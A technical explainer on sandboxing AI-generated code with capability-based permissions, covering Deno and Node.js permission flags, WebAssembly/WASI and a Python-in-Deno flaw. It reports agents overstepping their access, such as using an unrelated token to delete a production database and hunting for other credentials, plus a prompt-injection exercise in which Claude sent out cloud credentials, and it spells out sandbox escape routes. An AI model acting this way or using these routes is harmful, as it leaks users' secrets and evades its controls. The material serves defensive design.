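# Sandboxing AI-generated code with capability-based permissions instead of containers

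## Capabilities and ambient authority: the background

Capability-based sandboxing starts an untrusted program with no access to files, networks or secrets, and gives it only the resources its task requires. The idea comes from operating-system research of the 1960s. It has a new use now that language models write programs that run immediately, often before anyone has read them. The usual alternative is to put the whole program in a container or virtual machine, which provides something close to a complete computer and isolates the program from everything else.

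In both arrangements, the guest code is the untrusted, model-written program inside the sandbox, and the host is the program or machine that runs it and decides what it may access. An escape occurs when guest code gains access to the host that nobody granted it. A good deal of harm involves no escape, because the guest code uses access it had from the start.

### Why model-written code counts as untrusted

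Calling a program "untrusted" describes the precautions around it and implies no judgment of its author. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a reference chapter from a conference series for developers, applies the word equally to generated code, downloaded packages and ordinary buggy software. *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?* (Agrawal, 2026), a talk by a developer educator at the cloud company Cloudflare, lists three ways generated code can cause damage: broken code, excessive helpfulness and prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks in its coding agent, gives nearly the same list and adds a model that pursues a goal of its own.

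AI agents can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that deleted about 48,000 live working files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment. The agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. Docker, which sells container software, recounts a mistake by Claude Code from November 2025. The agent had created a folder named with a single tilde and then tried to delete it. The command shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

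Over-eager behaviour is harder to spot because it looks like competent problem-solving. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other keys to try. Environment variables are named settings that the operating system hands to each program, and developers often keep passwords in them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables and leaked live passwords.

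In April 2026, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent hit a credential mismatch in the test environment of the software company PocketOS. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but heise online's *AI agent deletes data* explains that it carried authority over the hosting provider's entire interface, including deletion.

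Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that a model takes as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the applicant's line and the recruiter's instructions reach it in the same form, whereas a database engine can keep commands and data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

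Models have become much better at resisting such text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation, commissioned by the company, of 72 attack scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with an automated checker switched on. However, the attacks had been tuned against an older model, and Anthropic writes that the checker does not eliminate risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which defences inside the model failed. A researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste in a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told Claude to read a cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a defence that looks for departures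 from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented the leak.

Human approval is a weak substitute for those limits. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. Developers guarding their own machines might do better than these testers did in a test environment. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands but still missed about one in nine.

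### Ambient authority and what a script inherits

In several of these accidents, the agent's commands ran with all of the user's permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function for opening a file. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or denies the request based on which user the program is running as. Requests to the kernel, such as for a file, a network connection or a new process, are called system calls.

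A Python script that a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's identity, so it can open every file the developer can open, including cloud credentials and the private key for logging in to servers. It can contact any address the machine can reach, and it normally gets the terminal's environment variables too. On Linux, a new program also usually keeps the open files and connections of the program that launched it, as AI Engineer points out, so a script may start with a live database connection that nobody meant to give it. Windows likewise gives a process its user's broad permissions. WASI's *Security* contrasts this model with WASI's own rule that code starts with no ambient authority.

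This behavior is intentional. It suits programs that people choose and trust, but it is a poor default for a program that an AI has just generated.

### The confused deputy

The classic argument against ambient authority is a story about a compiler. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) presents it as a nearly true account of events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in the system directory where it was installed, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

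Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse the system directory either, since some users have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory holds other sensitive files and will hold more later. The compiler acts for both its operators and its user, and it cannot indicate whose authority it is using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen logical operators.

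Hardy's solution replaces file names with direct references that carry their own permissions. The operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user gives it a reference to the place for debugging output. A user who has no access to the billing file has no reference to it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows the same fix on a modern Unix system, where the launching program opens the debug file and passes the open file to the compiler.

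A coding agent is in the compiler's position because it holds its user's authority and reads text from strangers. A programmer can write a compiler that keeps its two references apart, but there is no such assurance with a language model, which David C describes as an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice is therefore to assume the agent will be confused and to limit the authority it holds when that happens.

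### Capabilities and permission rules

Hardy's references are capabilities. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's history of capability systems, records that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966. In their design for a shared computer, every computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and gave the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. A program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not refer to an unlisted object.

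A capability, then, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. In many programming languages an ordinary object reference can do this job: code that holds the object can call its methods, and code that does not hold it cannot conjure one up. An open file in Unix comes close. The program holds a small number that stands for the file, and it cannot gain a new file by guessing numbers. (Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for a fixed set of administrator powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. Those are far too coarse to count here.)

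A permission rule is an entry in a policy that allows or denies an operation on a named path, host or variable. The guest code supplies a name, and a checker compares it with the policy's entries. Textbooks have often presented permission rules and capabilities as equivalent ways of storing the same table of who may do what. Miller and colleagues reply that the two look equivalent only while the table is fixed, and differ once programs create resources and pass access to one another. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) later proved in a formal model that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

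The difference between ambient authority and capabilities matters for sandboxing in two ways. First, a rule that allows everything in a folder fails if the folder contains a link to somewhere else and the checker looks at the path before following the link, a mistake Anthropic warns about. If the host opens the file itself and hands it over, the guest code has no path to manipulate, though the host must still open the right file. Second, a rule commonly covers a whole process, so a script and every package it imports share the same permissions, while a capability can be limited to one function.

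Rules still have advantages. Existing programs expect to open files by name, and a rule lets them run unchanged. A policy that denies everything except a short list also removes most ambient authority, although access to the items on that list is still ambient. Agrawal compares giving someone a building's master key and a list of ten thousand forbidden rooms with giving them keys to only the three rooms that matter. If a list of prohibitions omits something, the guest code can still access it, whereas the worst result of an omission from a list of grants is usually a program that does not work.

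### Attenuation and revocation

Attenuation means handing over a weaker version of a capability. A program with read and write access to a file might pass on read-only access, or one with a database connection might pass on a single query method that returns one customer's records. Agrawal recommends the database approach for generated code. Capsicum, a research system from 2010, brought attenuation to Unix by letting a program narrow the rights on an open file before passing it on.

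Capability systems can revoke access, meaning withdraw it later, by granting it through a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to its target. Miller and colleagues describe this standard method. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she gives him a forwarder to Carol and keeps the ability to turn it off. Once she turns it off, Bob still holds the forwarder, but neither he nor anyone he passed it to can use it to reach Carol. Critics long held that revocation was impossible in capability systems because nobody can reach into a program and remove a reference it already holds. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the earlier impossibility proofs went wrong by considering only the arrangement of access rights, when the forwarder works because of how it behaves.

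### What enforces the boundary

A capability or a rule is worth only as much as the component that enforces it. Five kinds of boundary are in common use.

A process is a running program with its own private memory. The kernel keeps that memory separate and decides whether to allow each system call. Private memory does not reduce the authority a process gets from its user, so a process is a useful sandbox only when the kernel restricts it further, for example by filtering its system calls.

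A container is a group of processes with a private view of the system, including its own file tree, network interfaces and process list. The host's kernel enforces that view and handles the container's system calls directly, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in the container escape. How much this weakens containers in practice is an empirical question and depends on how they are configured.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware and a monitor program on the host enforce the boundary between the microVM and the host. Code that takes over the microVM's kernel still has to break the monitor or the layers beneath it to escape. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division announced in 2018, is a well-known example.

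An isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine with its own memory, and many isolates can share one process. The engine enforces the boundary between them. The kernel treats them as a single process and cannot distinguish one isolate's actions from another's.

A language runtime, such as an interpreter, is the program that executes code in a given language. It can act as a boundary if it gives guest code no way to make system calls directly. Guest code can then reach the outside only by calling host functions, which the host supplies and runs. The runtime enforces this restriction, often from inside a process that has ambient authority of its own.

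### A sales script and three questions

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise one file of sales figures and post the summary to the company's reporting service. The model opens the file to check its columns before writing a script. One cell contains hidden text with instructions to fetch the private key from the user's home directory and send it to an outside address. The model treats these instructions as part of the task and writes a script that posts the summary and also sends the key.

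When the script runs as an ordinary process, the kernel allows everything it does, because the user has permission to read the key and connect to any address.

Under permission rules, the host allows the code to read one path and connect to one service. The network rule is an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations that sandboxed code may contact. The attempts to read the key and connect to the attacker both fail, provided the checker interprets paths and addresses correctly.

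Under capabilities, the host opens the sales file for reading and passes it to the script, along with a single host function that posts a summary. The script has no function for opening a path or contacting an address, so it cannot carry out the instructions about the key. The reporting service will require its own password or key, which the host can add to the request outside the sandbox. With this technique, called credential injection, guest code never holds the secret. Agrawal recommends it after admitting to the shortcut of putting a key in an environment variable, where any code in the sandbox can read it.

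The script can still put the entire sales file into the "summary" or post false figures, because both use access it properly holds. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it.

Real systems that run the sales script differ in what the host grants, what enforces the grant, and what an attacker gains if enforcement fails. A grant includes everything it makes possible, as PocketOS learned when a token for managing domains could also delete databases. The grant may be enforced by the kernel, a JavaScript engine, an interpreter, a network proxy or a monitor beneath a virtual machine, or by several of these at once. An attacker who breaks an interpreter inside a server process full of production passwords gets all of them, while one who breaks the same interpreter in a microVM with no credentials or network connection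 gets only the sales file, which the script could already read.

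## Deno: permission flags on a JavaScript runtime

Deno runs programs written in JavaScript or TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations, outside a web browser. Node.js, an older and more widely used runtime, by default gives a program and every package it imports all of the user's authority, while Deno gives a program almost none. According to Deno's security guide, *Security and permissions*, a program cannot use files, the network or environment variables, or launch other programs, until the user allows it.

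The user does this with flags on the command line, so a single line of text can hold the whole policy. Deno documents eight kinds of permission:

| Flag | What it permits | How the user can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | Reading files, listing folders, checking whether a file exists | To files or folders |
| `--allow-write` | Writing files | To files or folders |
| `--allow-net` | Outgoing requests, incoming connections, looking up host names | To hosts, addresses and ports |
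| `--allow-env` | Reading and setting environment variables | To named variables, or all with a given prefix |
| `--allow-sys` | Reading facts about the machine, such as its memory or user name | To particular functions |
| `--allow-run` | Starting subprocesses, meaning other programs | To named programs |
| `--allow-ffi` | Loading native libraries, meaning compiled machine code | To files or folders |
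| `--allow-import` | Importing code from the web | To hosts |

A flag with no value grants access to its whole category. Each flag has a `--deny` counterpart, and a denial always overrides a grant, so `--allow-read=/etc --deny-read=/etc/hosts` lets a program read the system's configuration folder except for one file. `--allow-all` turns the sandbox off.

If a program running in a terminal requests something that no flag covers, Deno pauses and asks the user. Without a terminal, or with `--no-prompt`, the request fails with a `NotCapable` error. It is better to run generated code with `--no-prompt`, given how readily people approved such requests in Anthropic's figures. Despite the error's name, Deno's flags are permission rules, not capabilities.

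### One file read, from the call to the check

When a script calls `Deno.readTextFile("./sales.csv")`, the call passes into the runtime's compiled code through an "op", because JavaScript cannot open files by itself. Deno's architecture notes compare ops to Linux system calls. Deno's file-handling code receives the path along with an access check, and applies the check as it opens the file.

In Deno's 2025 source code, the check first turns the path into an absolute one and removes any steps up to a parent folder, so that a script cannot disguise its destination with a roundabout path. If the user has granted all reads without exception, the check passes immediately. Otherwise it looks through the denials, which come from the flags and from any earlier refusals at a prompt, and looks at the grants only if no denial matches.

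A path matches a grant when it begins with the granted path, compared folder by folder. A grant for `/data` therefore covers `/data/2026/sales.csv` but not `/database`. If nothing matches, Deno prompts the user or throws the error, and it remembers the user's answer for the rest of the run. A script cannot list a folder that contains a forbidden file, so with the two `/etc` flags above, it can read most files in `/etc` but cannot list the folder.

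Once the check passes, Deno opens the file with the full authority of the user who started Deno. Only the runtime enforces the flags, so if the check has a bug or an operation skips it, the kernel will allow whatever that user could do.

Deno checks a symbolic link's location, not its target, so a script with read access to a folder can read an outside file through any link already in that folder. Deno makes exceptions for system folders that expose information about other processes, and a script needs unrestricted read and write access to create a new link. A host should still check a project folder for existing links before granting access to all of it.

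### Flags for the sales script

The agent's script has to read one file and contact one service. If the reporting service is at a host called `reports.internal`, this command is enough:

```
deno run --no-prompt --cached-only \
  --allow-read=./sales.csv \
  --allow-net=reports.internal:443 \
  summary.ts
```

The lines that the hidden text led the model to add now fail. When the script tries to read the private key, Deno throws `NotCapable` because the key's path does not begin with the path of the sales file. A connection to the outside address fails in the same way. An uncaught error stops the script, so if the theft attempt comes first, the script never sends the summary.

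The service's own password is harder to protect. If the host takes the shortcut of storing it in an environment variable and lets the guest code read it with `--allow-env=REPORT_KEY`, the code cannot send the password to an unapproved server, but it can print it, and the script's output normally goes back to the model.

The `--cached-only` flag stops the script from downloading code that is not already on the machine. Deno has this flag because it treats imports differently from other kinds of access.

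### Where the flags are coarse or have no effect

Before a program starts, Deno loads every module named in its import statements without checking read or network permissions, because it can work out the list without running any code. Once the modules run, the permission system applies to whatever they do, including any import whose target the program computes while running.

Exempting imports from read permission is reasonable for a developer's own program, but with generated code the model writes the import statements. If a project keeps a password in a TypeScript settings file, a generated script can import that file and get the password without read permission. It can then send the password to any host it is allowed to contact.

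A script can also import code from the web without a network grant if the code comes from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, or from one of seven hosts on a default list. Deno describes the seven as trusted registries and does not expect them to help anyone smuggle data out through request URLs. That judgment does not cover the code they deliver. The list includes GitHub's servers for raw files and snippets, where anyone can publish. Code imported from them runs with all of the script's permissions.

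Deno gives the same permissions to all code on one thread (one line of execution within a process), including any text that a script assembles and runs as code. The only way to separate permissions within a process is to use a Web Worker, a separate thread that a program can start with fewer permissions. This is a form of attenuation, because a worker cannot receive a permission that its parent lacks and it inherits the parent's denials. However, the host has to write the program that starts the worker, because an untrusted script may not confine itself.

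Deno's developers have experimented with finer rules. *feat(permissions): prototype per-API (capability) permissions*, a 2026 change to Deno's code, gives each function that accesses outside resources its own permission. A user could allow ordinary web requests to one company's servers but forbid lower-level connections to them. The prototype applies only to network access. The developers call these permissions capabilities, but they are still permission rules.

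`--allow-run` is one of two permissions that undo the sandbox. It lets a program start subprocesses, which run with the user's ordinary authority instead of the parent's flags. A script that can start Deno itself can therefore start a second copy with `--allow-all`. Naming specific programs, as in `--allow-run=git`, reduces the risk, but a script that can also write to the folder holding the named program can replace that program with its own. Unless `--allow-run` is unrestricted, Deno refuses to launch a program with environment variables that would make it load extra libraries, since this would be another way around the list.

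The other is `--allow-ffi`. Deno checks permissions when JavaScript calls into the runtime, but a native library makes its system calls directly and bypasses the check. Deno advises treating both permissions as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust a program. This is a limitation for coding agents, whose work is largely running compilers, test suites and version control.

### The permission broker and Deno's own advice

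An organisation that runs many scripts may want one program to make all the permission decisions. Deno can consult a permission broker, a separate process that the host writes and runs. When the host sets an environment variable to the address of a local connection to the broker, Deno ignores every allow and deny flag and shows no prompts. For each check, it sends the broker a short message with its process number, a request number, the time, the kind of permission and usually the path or host in question. The broker replies "allow" or "deny". If the connection drops or a reply has the wrong request number, Deno ends the program immediately.

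A broker can apply rules that flags cannot express. For example, it could let a script read the sales file and then refuse it all network access. It could also keep a single record of requests from a thousand machines. However, the message does not identify which module made the request, so the broker cannot distinguish the script from a package it imported. If the goal is only to see what a script uses, Deno can write each permission check to an audit log, optionally with the chain of function calls that led to it.

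Deno does not recommend its permission flags as the only protection against untrusted code. Its security guide warns that "untrusted code is still scary" and recommends combining four measures. The host should grant few permissions and prevent the program from loading more code. It should put the untrusted part in a worker with reduced permissions. It should add operating system restrictions, such as system call filters and memory limits. Finally, it should run everything in a virtual machine or microVM, so that the flags supplement this isolation rather than replace it.

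### Node.js: a seat belt

Node.js now has a permission model too, which a user turns on with the `--permission` flag. A program then needs further flags to use files, the network, subprocesses, native libraries and several other features. *Permissions*, in the Node.js 26.14.0 documentation, describes the model as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from touching things by accident, and states that it "does not provide security guarantees in the presence of malicious code."

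The gaps listed in the documentation fit that description. Node.js follows symbolic links out of the permitted folders. Code that obtains an already open file can use it regardless of the rules, except for a few operations that Node.js disables. A program with no permissions can signal another Node.js process belonging to the same user and make it open its debugging interface. The Node.js project considers that last gap the operating system's responsibility and suggests running the two programs under different user accounts.

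The sales script would be less safe under Node.js than under Deno. A flag can limit its file access to the sales file, so it could not read the private key through the normal file functions. But the Node.js configuration file sets network access to true or false, without a list of hosts, and Node.js does not restrict access to environment variables. A script with permission to post the summary could therefore send the sales file and every password in its environment to any address.

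One advantage of Node.js is that a program can permanently drop a permission, for example after reading its settings, although files and connections it has already opened stay open. In Deno, the runtime can ask the user to grant a revoked permission again, so revoking it is final only if prompts are off. Node.js also has an audit mode that reports what the rules would block without blocking it, which helps when adapting an existing program.

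Deno and Node.js both check permissions inside the process they are restricting. Deno presents its permission system as a security sandbox that needs reinforcement, while Node.js doesn't claim to provide a security sandbox. A project that ran Python inside Deno showed the risk of a host relying on process-wide rules to contain untrusted code.

### Python inside Deno: mcp-run-python

Pydantic, a company that makes tools for Python developers, released mcp-run-python to let AI models run Python they had written. It was a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. Python has no equivalent of Deno's flags, so the project used Deno to run Pyodide, which in turn ran the model's code. Pyodide is a version of the Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a portable binary format that JavaScript engines can run. The software developer Simon Willison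 (2025) wrote in *MCP Run Python* that he had explored the same trick two years earlier.

The project first ran Deno to install the packages that the Python code would need, with network access and permission to write to a single package folder. It then started Deno again to run the untrusted code. In Pydantic's source code, the second command grants permission to read the package folder and, by default, to access the whole network. It grants no permission to write files, access environment variables, start subprocesses or load native libraries. In the project's description on the Python Package Index, Pydantic concluded that the code was "therefore isolated from the rest of the operating system".

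That was largely true, but it didn't account for the server. Pyodide includes a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects, which is useful in a web page. In mcp-run-python, the JavaScript on the other side of the bridge was the server that received and answered requests from the AI application. Guest code could use the bridge to change the server.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25905 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, is dated 9 February 2026 and classifies it as improper isolation or compartmentalization. Deno's permission checks worked as designed. The guest code escaped from Pyodide into the host program but stayed inside the Deno process.

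GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes the most worrying consequence, tool shadowing. Guest code replaces one of the server's tools with a malicious one of the same name, which the AI application then calls as if it were the original. The entry calls the flaw critical but scores its severity at 5.8 out of 10, which is medium. That score is based on the assumptions that an attack is difficult and needs some action by a user. Those assumptions seem optimistic for a tool built to run code that nobody has read.

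The flags did limit the damage. In GitLab's example, an attacker replaces a file-reading tool with one that also sends the files elsewhere. The project's standard flags let the process read files only within its package folder, so the replacement tool could not have opened the user's documents by itself. The flags would also have blocked both Python and JavaScript code from writing files, reading environment variables or starting other programs.

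Deno's flags could not separate the guest code from the server, because both ran in the same thread and so had the same permissions. A malicious script could stay in the server's memory after its run ended and see the code and data in every later request. It could falsify the results returned to the model and, because network access was on by default, send what it saw to anyone. The flags also could not stop a script from using up the machine's memory. Pydantic's *MCP Run Python* lists this among the project's dangers and says Deno has no good way to limit memory use.

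A second flaw, found by Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog, was a flag that granted too much access. JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2026-001653029* (2026) explains that the unrestricted network permission included the host's own machine. Databases, development servers and similar programs often accept connections from the same machine without a password, on the assumption that only the user's own software can make them. Guest code could send requests to any of them.

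The project had an option to turn networking off, and a list of permitted hosts would also have closed this security hole. But when mcp-run-python took requests over HTTP, the server needed network permission to listen for them, and the guest code had all the server's permissions.

A stronger design would keep the server in one process and start a new Deno process, with its own flags, for each piece of Python. The flags would then apply only to the guest code, and anything it corrupted would disappear when the run ended. The obstacle is Pyodide's startup time. Pydantic concluded that there was no safe way to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable latency, and it archived the project on 30 January 2026, ten days before the two advisories appeared. Neither flaw is likely to get a fix. The company moved its effort to Monty, its own Python interpreter.

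In the project's retirement notice, Pydantic says that Pyodide and Deno both behave as advertised but "were not designed as sandboxes to run untrusted code". That is a little unfair to Deno, which calls itself a secure sandbox, though its guide also advises against relying on the sandbox alone for untrusted code.

### Deno's move to microVMs

In February 2026 the company behind Deno launched Deno Sandbox, a paid service that runs untrusted code in Linux microVMs in the company's cloud. Willison points out that it is a separate product from the runtime, despite the name. Customers can control it from Python without writing any JavaScript.

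Deno said it launched the service because, over the previous year, more of its hosting customers had built platforms where users generate code with a language model and the code runs immediately, without review. Such code often calls a language model itself, so it needs network access and a live API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. Deno argued that "Sandboxing the compute isn't enough" for such code, and that the host must also control where the code can connect and keep it from stealing the keys. The new service keeps the keys outside the microVM.

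The announcement advertises a product and does not mention any weakness in the permission flags. Still, a microVM removes several of their limits. Code inside it can start a shell, run a compiler or load a native library and remain sandboxed, because all of this runs on the microVM's own kernel. Each microVM also has a fixed amount of memory, between 768 MB and 4 GB, and lasts at most 30 minutes. Deno says a microVM starts in under a second.

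The host can still supply a list of permitted destinations, much like the value of an `--allow-net` flag, but a proxy enforces the list from outside the microVM, where guest code cannot tamper with it. For JavaScript and TypeScript, Deno recommends also using the flag inside the microVM, so that a request has to pass the runtime's check before it reaches the proxy.

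## WebAssembly and WASI: code that starts with no access

Deno supplies JavaScript with functions for opening files and connections, then checks a policy whenever a script calls one. WebAssembly, the format in which Pyodide runs, has no such functions, so code cannot open a file or a connection unless the host gives it a function for doing so. Developers can compile Rust, C and several other languages to WebAssembly, and browsers have run it for nearly a decade. To run it outside a browser, a host needs a separate runtime. Wasmtime, a widely used one, comes from the Bytecode Alliance, whose members include Mozilla, Akamai and F5.

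### Why a module cannot reach its host

A WebAssembly program comes as a file called a module. The module contains functions, a description of the memory they need, and a list of imports, which are functions the module needs from outside.

The runtime validates a module before running it, checking that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every call goes to a function that exists. The runtime's own compiler then translates the instructions into machine code. WebAssembly has instructions for arithmetic, memory access, branching and calling functions, but none for making a system call, so the module's author cannot write one.

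A module keeps its data in linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. When guest code reads byte 5,000, the runtime adds 5,000 to the block's starting address, so guest code never handles a real address. In the usual 32-bit form, an instruction adds two 32-bit numbers to get a position, so the highest position it can reach is just under 8 GiB. The runtime must stop any access past the end of the block. It can compare each position with the block's size, or it can leave a guard region after the block, a range of addresses with no memory mapped to them. An access to the guard region causes a processor fault, and the runtime then stops the guest code. Wasmtime uses both methods. The guard region is faster because it adds no work to in-bounds accesses.

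Machine code and return addresses are stored outside linear memory, so guest code cannot overwrite them. To call a function chosen while the program is running, guest code gives an index into a table, and the runtime checks the index and the function's type before calling it. A memory bug in a C program can still corrupt the program's own data, but only within its linear memory.

These protections depend on a correct compiler. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* records a 2023 bug in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, that calculated 35-bit addresses where WebAssembly allows only 33 bits. The bug let guest code read and write memory beyond the guard region.

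A WebAssembly module starts only after the host has supplied a function for each of its imports. A module with no imports can only calculate and return a result.

Host functions are also the easiest way to undo the sandbox, because they run with the host's authority. If a host supplies a function called `run_command` that passes text to the command shell, guest code can read any file and contact any address that the host's user can, even though the memory checks still work. Deno's `--allow-run` flag has the same effect. A function that fetches any web address is a milder version of the same mistake. The safest host functions do one narrow job, such as posting text to a single fixed address.

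### WASI: directories as handles

If every host defined its own functions, a program written for one would not run on another. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of imports for files, clocks, random numbers and networking. Its first version is called P1.

Under P1, the host opens some directories before the module starts and gives the module a numbered handle for each, called a preopened file descriptor. To open a file, the module passes one of these handles and a path to `path_open`, which looks up the path starting from that directory. No P1 function opens a file from a path alone. A WASI program therefore indicates whose authority it is using each time it opens a file, by choosing a handle. The compiler in Hardy's story had no way to do this when it wrote to a file.

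Most existing programs open a path such as `/data/sales.csv` without any handle. For these programs, a support library inside the module finds a preopened directory whose name matches the start of the path, then calls `path_open` with that directory's handle and the rest of the path. If no directory matches, the library returns an error without calling the host.

The runtime follows the path one step at a time, blocking any step above the starting directory and any symbolic link that leads outside it. Deno, by contrast, lets a script follow a symbolic link out of a permitted folder if the link already exists. The host can also attenuate, or restrict, a handle. Wasmtime has separate permissions for a directory and the files in it, so a host can make the files read-only.

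### Components and the sales script

P1 functions exchange little more than numbers and positions in linear memory. The second version, P2, uses components, which are modules packaged with a typed description of their imports and exports, written in a small language called WIT. Functions can then accept text, lists and records, as well as handles that guest code cannot forge. Files, networking, environment variables, clocks and randomness are separate imports. According to WASI, anyone can inspect a component's list of imports in its file before running it.

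Components do not share memory, and the runtime copies data between them. A host can therefore put a script in one component and a third-party library in another, and give only the script access to files. Deno cannot separate them this way within a thread.

Under P2, guest code had to pass a network handle to each function that opened a connection or looked up a host name. The third version, P3, drops that handle. The host still decides whether a component has network access, but if it does, any code inside the component can use it. This is more convenient for programmers, and it makes network access less like a capability and more like a rule for the whole component.

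The agent's sales script needs one file and one way to send its summary. A WIT description of those grants could be:

```
world sales-summary {
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.2.0;
  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.2.0;
  import post-summary: func(text: string) -> result<_, string>;
  export run: func();
}
```

The first two imports let the component use directories the host has opened. The third is a host function that takes some text and returns either success or an error message. The last line is the function the host calls to start the script. A real component usually needs a few more imports, such as one for printing.

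The description lets the component use files but doesn't specify which ones. The host decides that when it starts the component. Wasmtime preopens directories, not single files, so the host creates a directory containing only a copy of the sales file and gives the component a read-only handle to that directory under the name `/input`.

The script cannot open the private key in the user's home directory because no preopened directory matches the path. If it tries to reach the key through `/input/../`, the runtime blocks access above `/input`. It cannot contact the attacker's address because it has no import for making connections. The host's `post-summary` function adds the reporting service's password to the request, so the script never holds the password. The script can still send the whole sales file to the reporting service, as it could under any of the earlier arrangements.

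### Limits on computation

A script with no access to anything can still run forever or use up the machine's memory. Pydantic found no good way to limit memory in Deno, but WebAssembly runtimes can do it easily because guest code has to request more linear memory when it runs out, and the host can refuse.

Wasmtime has two ways to limit running time. The first is fuel, a counter that falls as guest code executes instructions and stops the code at zero. A program with the same input always stops at the same point, which helps with debugging, but counting slows the program. The second is a timeout based on epochs. The host raises a shared number at regular intervals, and guest code compares it with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. This slows the program less than fuel does, but the exact stopping point varies.

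Neither method limits the work that guest code can make the host do. In February 2026 Wasmtime fixed a flaw that let guest code make WASI's host functions allocate unlimited memory. vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, a list of the runtime's known flaws, records another from July, in which guest code could use up the host's supply of open files by calling one function in a loop. A host still needs its own limits on each function it supplies.

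### Willison's MicroPython sandbox

The model would probably write the sales script in Python, which, unlike Rust, does not compile directly to WebAssembly. Python programs can create and execute new code while they run, so they need an interpreter present. The usual solution is to compile the interpreter to WebAssembly and give it the script as text.

*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a sandbox that Willison built in June for his own software. His projects, including the data-exploration tool Datasette, accept plugins, and each plugin runs with all of the application's authority. He wanted the sandbox to run plugin-like code and small programs that an AI agent writes while answering a question about a database.

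Willison had six requirements. The sandbox had to install with an ordinary Python package command, with no extra steps for his users. It had to limit memory and processor time, so that a loop adding to a string forever could not crash the application. File access had to be either absent or restricted to files he named, and all network traffic had to go through a layer he controlled. The sandboxed code had to be able to call host functions, since it would be of little use without any access to the application. The software also had to be robust, supported and documented. Willison says he has lost count of the sandbox projects he has seen with warnings that they are not actively maintained.

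He considered JavaScript engines, which browsers use to run hostile code, but found them complicated and hard to embed in a Python program. Most projects that embed one in Python warn against using them for completely untrusted code. Wasmtime has a maintained Python package that installs on the common operating systems. Pyodide runs only in a browser or Node.js, so it didn't help. Products other than mcp-run-python that use Pyodide as a sandbox have also had security problems. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that flaws presented at the August security conference affected seven of them.

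Willison chose MicroPython, a small version of Python 3 for microcontrollers. An AI model researching the idea for him found an experimental change by Yamamoto Takahashi that added WASI support. Willison gave the research to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and told it to build the package, including a script to compile MicroPython to WebAssembly.

The hardest part was keeping variables between runs. The compiled interpreter starts, runs one piece of code and stops, which loses everything in memory. An agent working through a database needs to load some data in one step and use it in the next. Willison solved this by having a small program inside MicroPython call a host function that waits for more code. When the application sends a new piece, the host function returns it, and the program runs it and calls the host function again. The interpreter keeps running between steps, so a variable set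 to 10 in one step can be increased to 15 in the next.

MicroPython can run ordinary Python code with loops, functions and text processing, but it includes only a small part of Python's standard library. It also cannot load packages built as native code for the standard interpreter, such as the data-analysis library pandas, which models often use for tasks like the sales summary. The host must either tell the model to avoid such packages or supply host functions that do the same work. Pydantic's Monty is another way to sandbox Python.

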